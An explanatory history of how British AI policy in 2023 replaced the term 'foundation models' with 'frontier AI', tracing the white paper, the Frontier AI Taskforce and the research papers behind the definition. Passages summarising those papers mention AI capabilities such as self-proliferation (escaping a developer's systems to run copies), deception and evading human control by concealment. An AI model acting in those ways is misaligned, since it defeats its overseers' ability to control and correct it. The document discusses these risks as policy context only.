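# How British government policy adopted the term "frontier AI"

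## Foundation models in British AI policy before summer 2023

"Frontier AI" is the British government's term for highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Ministers and officials adopted it in the second half of 2023. Until then, their papers discussed many of the same models and companies under the term "foundation models", which is defined by how developers build a model and how others reuse it, regardless of its capability. The two terms cover different sets of models, so the choice between them affected which companies and risks British AI policy addressed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government created in February 2023, has been in charge of this policy.

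### What a foundation model is

The older term, "foundation model", comes from Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined it as any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. First a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text, images or other data, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as guessing a missing word in a sentence. Then the developer or a customer adapts the model to a particular job, for example by fine-tuning (further training on examples of that job) or by prompting, which needs only a written description of it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2. Users could adapt GPT-3 by prompting alone, an ability that nobody had specifically trained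 it for or expected.

The Stanford group rejected "language model" as too narrow, since some of these systems handle images or protein sequences. They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that the models were unfinished and needed adapting. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is incomplete and supports other things. They also liked the word's implied warning that a badly built foundation can lead to disaster, and wrote that they could not yet tell whether the foundation these models provided was sound. Their definition does not depend on how capable a model is, so a model that meets it will still do so after newer models surpass it. Their examples included both Google's BERT, which researchers normally had to fine-tune for each task, and GPT-3, which they often did not.

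Narrow AI is designed for a single task or a small set of tasks. *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of a bank's model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default but could not also chat with the bank's customers. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks. The institute treated "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" as near-synonyms, and *What is a foundation model?* (2026), a guide from the law firm RPC, still equates them. The emphasis differs slightly, since "general-purpose" refers to the range of things a model can do and "foundation" to its place underneath other products.

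OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported that Stripe, Khan Academy and Duolingo would all have it in their products. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute listed products that used it: Microsoft's Bing Chat, a Duolingo subscription that explained answers to language learners, a Khan Academy tutor called Khanmigo, and an assistant from Be My Eyes for people who are blind or have low vision. OpenAI was the developer, the firm that trained the model, and the other organisations were deployers, which put it to use in a product or service. Bommasani and colleagues called the growing reliance on a few models homogenisation, and noted that both improvements and defects in a base model spread to everything built on it. A flaw in GPT-4 could therefore appear in the search engine, the language course and the tutor.

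### The term reaches ministers

In British government, the term "foundation model" at first had more to do with industrial strategy than with regulation. In December 2022 the AI Council, an expert committee that advised the government, sent ministers a memo urging rapid action to build national capability in foundation models. Its follow-up, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), explained that training these models took so much computing power, data and skill that a few large companies led the field. Estimates of the cost of training GPT-3 ranged from $5 million to $12 million. The Council feared a technology gap that Britain would find harder to close each year. Tech Monitor reported that one Council member, Adrian Joseph of BT, told MPs that the country was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own large language models (LLMs), which are foundation models trained on text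 and used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The Council's note covered more than growth. It listed seven functions that British policy should perform, beginning with rigorous testing of what foundation models can and cannot do and ending with access to the capabilities that national security requires. It also listed biased output, false information, loss of privacy, monopoly and lost jobs as harms.

By then, ministers had acted on the request for capability. In the *Integrated Review Refresh* of March 2023, an update of foreign and security policy, the UK Government promised a taskforce of government and industry experts to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", but the passage does not mention safety. Sovereign capability here means the capacity to build and run the technology without depending entirely on foreign suppliers.

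### Rules for uses, not technologies

On 29 March DSIT published its plan for regulation and opened a public consultation on it. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a statement of policy that ministers put before Parliament. Its central idea was context-based regulation, in which existing regulators would govern uses of AI in their own sectors and the government would not regulate the technology itself. The relevant part is headed "Regulating the use – not the technology".

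*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the March 2023 white paper, argues that an AI system's risk depends on what it is used for, and that existing regulators understand those uses best. It gives the example of a system that looks for superficial scratches on machinery, which poses little risk even in critical infrastructure, so not all AI used there should be classed as high-risk. Similarly, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

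The government gave regulators five principles to keep them roughly consistent with one another. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, explainable to a degree that suits the risk, and fair. It should be clear who is accountable for them, and anyone harmed by an AI decision should have a way to contest it. The principles had no legal force at first. The government expected to add a duty on regulators to have due regard to them when parliamentary time allowed, but kept the option of dropping that duty if monitoring showed it was unnecessary. It planned a set of central functions inside government to watch for new risks and for gaps between regulators, but no new AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, used her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023) to contrast the plan with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere". The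 law firm Freshfields read the white paper as a rejection of a wide-ranging law like the European Union's AI Act.

This design affected how precisely the government had to define its terms. A law that puts duties on a class of models has to define the class precisely, because companies will want to know whether they are in it. The UK Government explained that it was making no blanket rules for particular technologies, including LLMs, and so did not need rigid legal definitions. It described AI itself loosely, by its adaptivity (a system learns patterns from data and may do things its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (some systems act without a human's continuing control). The paper's note on terminology included an entry for "foundation model", but a footnote explained that the entries were not legal definitions, and no rule yet depended on which models the term covered.

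### Section 3.3.3 and the supply chain

Foundation models were hard to fit into this scheme, and officials gave them their own section, 3.3.3. There the UK Government defined them as an emerging type of general-purpose AI, trained on vast quantities of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition is close to the one in the Stanford report, which the section cites, but the government described the data as "vast" rather than "broad". It added that researchers had reached no consensus on how the models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do.

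The main worry in the section is responsibility. A small number of organisations developed foundation models, and far more built them into products. Some developers kept close control of their models, while others released them openly, which widened access but could cause harm where guardrails were missing. The models were also opaque, so when a product went wrong, it could be hard to establish whether the developer or the deployer was at fault, and harder still to decide which of them should be held responsible.

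The government's general rule was that legal responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to identify, assess and reduce the risk. It warned that placing too much liability on businesses that merely use AI would discourage them from adopting it, and that making developers of foundation models too liable for how others might use them in different settings would hamper innovation. Officials wrote that it was too soon to decide about liability, and for the time being they looked to technical standards and to assurance techniques such as audits and impact assessments.

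Case study 3.9 in the paper concedes that LLMs were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any single regulator, because they are general in purpose and spread through many supply chains. Suppose one firm builds a medical device and another a financial service on the same model, which gives confidently false answers. The medicines regulator can deal with the device and the financial regulator with the service. Neither has obvious authority over the company that trained the model, although fixing the model itself would help everyone who relies on it. Bommasani and colleagues had described the same difficulty in research two years earlier, noting that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about a model that people might adapt to almost anything. Context-based regulation works well for specific systems but has much less to offer for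 the models beneath them, and the UK Government was not at that point planning to extend any regulator's remit.

The March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* concluded that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature", saying this would risk stifling innovation, preventing adoption and distorting the British AI industry. Regulators could still issue guidance to developers and deployers of large language models (LLMs), for instance on telling users when AI is in use or what data went into training. The central government functions proposed in the paper would make LLMs a core focus of their monitoring.

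### Counting compute

In the case study, officials suggested that the government might track the impact of LLMs by monitoring training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This proposal did not fit the rest of the scheme. Officials thought compute was much easier to assess and govern than data or talent, and they raised the possibility of a statutory duty to report models over a certain size. They gave no figure, but legislators abroad later turned the idea into numerical thresholds. Officials also recognised that if development became increasingly open-source, compute would be a poorer guide to who had access to powerful models, since a group can download a model without having to train it.

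The footnote to this passage cites evidence submitted to an official review of Britain's computing needs. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) was written by people at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a policy think tank), the University of Cambridge and the AI developer Anthropic. It argued that compute is fairly easy for officials to count and that a few suppliers and users account for most of it, so the government could use it to learn about risky development and to intervene. It proposed tiers of oversight based on the amount of compute. After the official review came out, some of the same people judged its treatment of the subject inadequate. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues), co-signed by Girish Sastry of OpenAI, asked the government to make AI companies report their training runs and possibly, in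 future, apply for licences.

A reporting duty of this kind would apply to a model before anyone had put it to use, which the white paper elsewhere tried to avoid. It would also separate foundation models by scale, a rough proxy for capability, which the Stanford definition did not do. The case study therefore already suggested a different category, consisting of the largest models and the few companies able to train them, though officials offered the reporting duty only as an example of what monitoring might involve.

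The section ended with three consultation questions that closely followed its concerns. The government asked what challenges foundation models, including open-source ones, would pose for regulators trying to determine legal responsibility (F1), whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing foundation models (F2), and whether other approaches would work better (F3). It did not ask directly whether some foundation models might be dangerous enough to need their own rules. The consultation drew 409 written responses, according to Freshfields. The UK Government's official response to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024, used different wording, with a section on new responsibilities for developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems".

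### Extreme risk in Box 3.2

The government had already considered catastrophic risks from AI. In Box 3.2 of the white paper, which covers the central function for assessing risk, it undertook to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as AI biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival, and artificial general intelligence usually means a system that could do any task a human can. Section 3.3.3 also mentions that developers were working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

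The paper does not connect these concerns to a class of models. It lists existential risk as one entry for a cross-government risk register, in a box that also states that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating a certain degree of risk. It discusses foundation models some pages later, mostly as a problem of liability. Concern about extreme risk therefore appeared in British policy before the term "frontier AI", which later tied that concern to particular models and their developers.

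### The £100 million taskforce

On 24 April 2023, the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which would help the UK build and adopt safe AI. The taskforce would start with £100 million, on top of about £900 million already promised for a supercomputer and a national AI research facility. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had procured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

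The taskforce's stated purposes were mostly economic. It would build sovereign capability so that public services could benefit from foundation models, and it would encourage firms across the economy to adopt them. It would spend its funding on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. The government expected faster diagnosis and drug discovery in health care and less routine work for teachers. It also cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the rate of national productivity growth.

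Safety was more prominent than in March. Donelan now said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the taskforce would put this first. She said this would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt the technology. Safety here means roughly what it means for an aircraft, a quality that makes people willing to use the product. The release does not discuss terrorists using a model to build a weapon, or a system acting against its makers' intentions. The body was still called the Foundation Model Taskforce when the UK Government (2023) named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as its chair on 18 June, but it was renamed within months.

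## Where the term "frontier AI" came from

When Hogarth took over the taskforce in June 2023, the phrase "frontier AI" was already at least five years old. Journalists and academics had used it loosely for advanced research, and AI companies had begun to call their largest models "frontier" models. In July 2023 a group of researchers from companies, universities and think tanks gave the term the meaning that the British government adopted that September.

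### An adjective for new technology

English speakers have used "frontier" as an adjective for leading technology since at least the 1950s. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced the word's path to AI in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public from shortly before the British AI summit that November. She began with the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology" and gives two examples, both by writers who meant the word as praise. The first, from a 1955 American ordnance journal, concerns guided missiles. The second, a tweet from 2018, lists AI among the frontier technologies that might help with development and health problems.

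Nerlich then searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for the phrase. She skimmed results from 2006 onwards and found the first real uses in about 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese news sources. In March 2018 China Daily reported that Wan Gang, the science minister, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later CIO Magazine wrote that China was ahead in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus, a database of academic articles, gave her nine results for "frontier AI", the earliest a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. The longer phrase "frontier artificial intelligence" produced three results, the earliest a 2019 article on finance by Chinese researchers, which counted expert systems among the frontier technologies. Expert systems, which follow rules written by people, were fashionable in the 1980s, so "frontier"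 can hardly have meant the most capable models of the day.

In some of these examples, it isn't clear that "frontier" describes AI. "Frontier AI research" can mean research at the frontier of AI just as easily as research on a class of systems called frontier AI. The searches therefore show that people were putting the words together by 2018, but not that they meant a category of AI. Earlier uses may well exist, since Nerlich had to pick through hundreds of irrelevant results such as "the next frontier", and she noted that the Chinese uses needed more research.

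### Companies and policy researchers, 2021 to May 2023

In 2021 it was still possible to argue for government oversight of advanced AI without relying much on the word "frontier". In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, across the whole field rather than just a handful of leading models. Their executive summary does not contain "frontier", and they wrote of "increasingly capable, broad-purpose systems" when discussing harder problems to come. Most of their examples were technologies already in use, such as facial recognition and social media recommendation systems.

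A year later Clark co-wrote an Anthropic paper that did use the word. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared the cost of new models with that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student had trained about ten years earlier on one desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. It justified the comparison in a footnote by calling AlexNet, for its time, "a frontier model in terms of computational consumption". The term here described how much computing power a model used by the standards of its day, regardless of whether it could harm anyone. AlexNet therefore stopped being a frontier model once others used more.

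Later writers connected the word with an argument from the same paper. Ganguli and colleagues observed that a model's general performance improves smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. A harmful ability might appear just as abruptly, and developers who had studied only smaller models would not expect it. If so, there is a reason to treat the largest models separately.

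By March 2023 Anthropic was using the word to explain why the company existed. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published three weeks before the British white paper, it wrote that safety research on "frontier" AI systems was necessary. It put the adjective in quotation marks there, but used "frontier models" without them in a heading. Anthropic reasoned that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. It concluded that a laboratory that cared about safety had to stay near the leading edge, even at some risk of hastening the deployment of dangerous technology. The conclusion was convenient for a company that was starting to sell such models, though Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off, and the observation about abrupt abilities gives the argument some support.

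*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May, referred to "frontier AI developers" and made the first attempt to define the frontier, though it called its definition loose. Google DeepMind employees led the work, and the 21 authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes. A frontier model had to come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and to differ from other models in its scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. The paper included the first condition because a more capable model offers more opportunities to cause harm, and the second because researchers understand a novel model less well. It conceded that measuring "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

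This definition depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models, and leaves open whether the model is dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models for danger. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, which means escaping from the developer's systems and running copies elsewhere. They were concerned with extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or comparable political disruption. They expected these risks to be concentrated in frontier models in the near term, so evaluators should test those models first.

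The group also criticised policies that judge AI only by its use. They had in mind the draft EU AI Act, with its list of high-risk applications, but the criticism applies equally to the British white paper's context-based regulation. Shevlane and colleagues argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a setting that looks safe, which would include the white paper's online clothes shop. Ganguli and colleagues had described a mild case of this. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

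### *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023

On 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed frontier AI as a category for regulation. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and two came from the law firm Akin Gump. According to a note in the paper, the authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers did not endorse the paper.

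Seven of the 24 had also signed the May paper, including Anderljung, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Whittlestone. Whittlestone had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank whose staff had helped bring compute monitoring into the British debate.

The group started from the Stanford definition of a foundation model and defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Unlike the May paper, the group made possible harm part of the term's meaning. The harm could be physical or a disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, and it could result from deliberate misuse or an accident.

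Anderljung and colleagues admitted that they did not know exactly where to draw the line, and gave four examples of abilities that might cross it:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from the user
- attacking computer systems with unprecedented skill, to the point of catastrophic harm
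- evading human control by deception and concealment

The evidence behind these examples was uneven, as the paper's footnotes show. On weapons, the authors cited researchers who had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but that system was narrow AI, which their definition excludes. On cyberattacks, they acknowledged that automatic discovery of software flaws might eventually help defenders more than attackers. It was unclear whether AI models would come to deceive the people in charge of them, but the authors thought it "rash to dismiss the possibility".

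#### Why "could"

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" deliberately defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, rather than those that do. It said that the foundation models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities as dangerous as the ones it described. A definition limited to models that do have them would have covered no model on the market in July 2023. It would also have applied too late, because many of the proposed safeguards, such as a risk assessment before release, apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper recommended that regulators assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need rules.

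This left the problem of how a regulator would recognise a model that merely could be dangerous. The paper suggested looking at foundation models that advance the state of the art, and initially identifying them by the very large amount of computing power used in training. In practice, a definition about danger therefore depended on a test of relative capability, with compute as a stand-in. The paper acknowledged that this was rough, because better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute, and a model can be dangerous without leading the field. It also said that its wording was too imprecise for use in law, and explored alternatives in an appendix.

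Over time, the two kinds of definition can cover different models. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, pointed out that a future model could be very powerful by 2023 standards but well behind the leaders when it appeared. The July definition would presumably cover such a model, while a relative one would not. This case matters a good deal to regulators because many more people are likely to have access to a model that is a few years behind.

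#### Why not "general-purpose AI"

Anderljung and colleagues explained in a footnote that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with its use in the EU AI Act and other legislation. The draft EU definition at the time covered any system that could be adapted to a wide range of applications it was not specifically designed for. They used "frontier AI" for a narrower class of systems with similarly broad uses, "but whose capabilities are relatively advanced and novel".

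Writers have often ignored the distinction. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) equates "so-called frontier models" with general-purpose AI systems, the confusion the footnote was meant to prevent, and contrasts both with narrow models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, found that people also frequently use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably.

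#### Three problems for regulators

The group's case for special rules rested on three problems. One, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem, was that dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably and developers may fail to notice them. GPT-3's arithmetic results are a harmless example of an ability emerging this way. A developer cannot list a new model's abilities from its design alone, and if a regulator waits until a hazard is known, the model may already be on sale.

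The deployment safety problem arises even when the developer knows what the model can do. Developers commonly release a foundation model to everyone at once, through a chatbot or an interface that other companies can build on, and it ends up in many different products, possibly including safety-critical ones. Some of its many users will try to misuse it, and according to the paper, no existing method could reliably stop them.

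Proliferation makes both problems harder to manage, because models can spread quickly and anyone with their own copy may be able to get around the developer's safeguards. British officials had touched on this in the white paper's passage on compute. Anderljung and colleagues saw proliferation as a reason to act before release, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

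Because of these problems, they argued, governments would have to be involved throughout a model's development and after its release. They thought self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough. They proposed safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report their work, and ways to enforce compliance, which might include licences for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. The standards would include risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and continued monitoring after release.

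All of this conflicted with the white paper's context-based approach, but the July paper offered ministers a way to make an exception to it. If the dangerous models were few and their developers identifiable, the government could deal with those directly and leave other uses of AI to existing regulators. The paper presented frontier regulation as one part of a broader policy and said that the risks of current AI systems also needed urgent attention.

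### Did OpenAI coin the term?

In October 2023, as DSIT publicised the agenda for its summit, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who writes about responsible AI, complained on Twitter that the government had let the industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked him for a source. The earliest proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper, whose authors came mostly from outside OpenAI, but he understood that the phrase was older. The exchange prompted Nerlich to start her search.

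Stilgoe was almost certainly wrong about who first used the phrase. Nerlich found it in print from five years before the July paper, and none of the early examples she quotes comes from OpenAI. News and journal databases miss a lot, including talks and internal documents, so an earlier use at OpenAI is conceivable. But Stilgoe's post, as Nerlich quotes it, offers no evidence of one. Probably nobody coined the phrase in any meaningful sense, because "frontier" was a common adjective for technology and anyone could put it in front of "AI".

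People have made a similar mistake about the origin of "hallucination", the usual word for false statements that a chatbot makes confidently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) reports that popular histories credit the word to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI, but that computer scientists had already introduced it several times, with different meanings in different subfields.

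The companies did have a large part in defining the term, as distinct from coining it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the authorship is right as a head count, since four of the 24 authors were at OpenAI. But the paper's note on contributions credits three people with the fullest role, covering writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction, and two of them, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. Google DeepMind employees had led the group that produced the looser definition in May.

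The companies were also the term's most effective promoters. OpenAI put the July paper on its own website the day it was published. On 26 July it joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which used "frontier" in a relative sense, for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. In a written statement to US senators, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic repeated almost word for word the company's explanation of why safety research on "frontier" systems was necessary. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes how "frontier AI regulation" became a common expression and how the notion of frontier AI "proved useful enough to gain currency" with both the American developers and the British government. By 31 October, the day before the summit, The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity*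 (2023) was calling frontier AI "the latest buzzword".

Stilgoe's broader complaint is therefore better supported than his etymology. Developers of the most advanced models helped define the category and did much to spread it. It is harder to establish whether this made the category serve their interests. The July paper proposed reporting duties and possibly licences for these companies. It is unusual for an industry to lobby for such rules, although established firms can sometimes bear the costs more easily than new competitors. The government had also put catastrophic risks on its list in March, before the July paper appeared.

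### Objections to the word, and the case for it

Some critics object to the term itself. The subtitle of Gina Helfrich's article *The harms of terminology* (2024), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, calls for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term but acknowledges the accusation that it promotes "a specific worldview".

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders set out the historical objection in an essay for the magazine Jacobin, which the blog Schneier on Security republished in February 2024 as *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*. For most of the twentieth century, they wrote, Americans followed the historian Frederick Jackson Turner in crediting the western frontier with their national character. Later historians drew attention to the people settlers displaced and killed, and to how the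 idea of an open frontier made this look acceptable. Schneier and Sanders called the metaphor a "permission structure" for exploitation and thought it could do the same for AI. They compared AI companies' use of copyrighted material to California gold miners' private claims on public land and water. They also cited the Kenyan workers OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process data, some of it describing extreme violence, though they did not equate this with slavery.

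Schneier and Sanders's essay is persuasive about the word's associations but weaker on its effects on AI policy. Companies would have had the same reasons to use copyrighted text and cheap labour if they had called their products "advanced AI", and the essay does not show anyone invoking the frontier to justify either practice. Anderljung and colleagues had used the word to argue for more regulation. Nerlich compared it to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest either pioneering work or danger ahead. The essay's history of the phrase is also doubtful. Schneier and Sanders wrote that people had called the foundation models behind chatbots "frontier AI" as early as 2018, but none of the 2018 examples that Nerlich quotes refers to such models.

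Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues were more concerned with power than with the metaphor. They argued that describing "frontier AI" as a turning point for humanity raised questions that the 2023 summit largely passed over: who sets the agenda for developing the technology, who controls the means of producing it, and who stands to gain or lose. A definition based on what a model can do doesn't address these questions. This seems a more serious objection than the colonial one, because changing the adjective would not resolve it.

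*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post advising people who wanted to influence governments, judged "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing only the few most advanced current models. "Advanced AI" is plainer, but it leaves open how advanced a system has to be. "Artificial general intelligence" puts many people off because it sounds like science fiction. The post also suggested that "frontier" was well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, citing John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a recent bill called the Endless Frontier Act. But it noted that one person associated the word with American expansion and colonialism, and that people who used the term might appear more sympathetic to industry than they were. It mentioned "highly capable foundation model" as a possible substitute that policymakers might find easier to understand, since they already knew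 "foundation model" from the debate on the EU AI Act.

That advice appeared after the July paper and the founding of the Forum, so it cannot explain why either group chose the word. But it confirms that people working on AI policy were choosing terms partly for the impression they would make. That isn't improper, but a word that appeals to politicians because it evokes discovery is less neutral than "large" or "recent".

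Usage has continued to vary. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote the July paper, but in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* he adopted the relative definition that the British government was using by then. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed compute threshold. It includes leading models in specialised domains as well as general-purpose ones, and the agents and robots that developers build on them. This definition is much wider than the one Anderljung and colleagues proposed, and in some ways closer to the loose way the adjective was used in 2018.

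## How "frontier AI" replaced "foundation models" in government documents

By June 2023 British ministers were calling the leading AI companies "frontier labs", but the body they had set up to work with those companies was still called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and over the next two months "frontier AI" became the main term in its papers on AI safety. The taskforce's work had begun to change before it was renamed, and some parts of the state never adopted the new term.

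### "Frontier labs" and the Foundation Model Taskforce

The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), used the phrase "the next technological frontier", but only as a figure of speech. The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce to advance Britain's AI capability and improve public services. They and Sunak also discussed risks, from disinformation to existential threats.

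Two weeks later the government applied the word to particular companies and systems. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, described the same three firms as the "most advanced frontier AI labs" and said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". It defined neither phrase. The taskforce's job was still to "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

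On 12 June Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the three companies he called "the frontier labs" would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. He also described the taskforce's £100 million as spending on AI safety and said no other government was dedicating as much. In April ministers had intended the money for infrastructure and public service procurement.

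The UK government's announcement of 18 June, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, does not contain the word "frontier". The taskforce would help build British capabilities in foundation models, as ministers had planned in April, but "a key focus" in the months before the summit would be safety research. It would also inform international work on safety standards. The taskforce therefore had much of its safety role almost three months before it was renamed.

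### The change of name

The new term spread first through announcements about the summit. In late August the government chose Bletchley Park as the venue, and Bletchley Park's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* said the talks would cover the safe development and use of "frontier AI technology". On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit. The first three concerned "frontier AI" or "frontier AI safety", and none mentioned foundation models. The term was evidently still unfamiliar to readers, because *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a notice from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, explained frontier models as "the most powerful AI systems".

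Hogarth announced the renaming three days later, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He attributed it to "these potentially significant frontier risks", by which he meant risks that grow as models become more capable. He wrote that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that one that gets better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. He wanted a neutral third party to test for such abilities because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

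This explains why the taskforce wanted to concentrate on the most capable models, but not why it needed a new name. The leading models were foundation models, so it could have tested them as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The old term was probably too broad. It included many small or outdated models that posed no new danger, so it didn't make clear which ones worried the government. But Hogarth did not give this reason explicitly, and he had not yet dropped the old term himself. In a press quotation that day, which appears in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, he said he was working for "the safe and reliable development of foundation models".

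On 19 September Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, explained the new name more fully to MPs in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). She wrote that the government had chosen it "explicitly acknowledging" the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI and systems that could threaten public safety and global security. Her wording implies that the taskforce already had this role, which fits the June announcement. She used "frontier AI" throughout her account of the summit and the taskforce, but on regulation she wrote of "the advanced capabilities of frontier AI and foundation models" without explaining how the two were related.

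### From building models to testing them

Hogarth gave evidence on 12 September at the first hearing of a House of Lords inquiry. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Baroness Harding remarked that her briefing from the week before had used the taskforce's old name, and asked him what the taskforce was for. He answered that its core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant enough expertise inside government to assess AI companies' models independently. He thought that OpenAI had made an earnest effort to document its safety testing of GPT-4, but that governments could not keep relying on companies to assess themselves.

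Harding asked whether the taskforce was now meant to reduce risks rather than create opportunities for Britain. Hogarth said it was not, and called the matter "a sequencing challenge". He said national security came first because people in the field were warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the taskforce would build up its other work in parallel. So far it had spent its money mainly on recruiting AI researchers, and had ten with what he called real frontier expertise. Harding also pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist. Its members included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth replied that he had been in the job for only 11 weeks and would appoint more people. He added that the board already included a practising family doctor.

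The April plans survived the renaming. Security on Screen's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce* reproduces the press release about the change, which lists two other parts of the taskforce's mission: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's capabilities. The taskforce would develop these in the following months, as its safety research got under way. Donelan also promised public-sector uses of frontier models in her statement. This work had been the taskforce's main purpose in April, but by September it came after evaluating risks.

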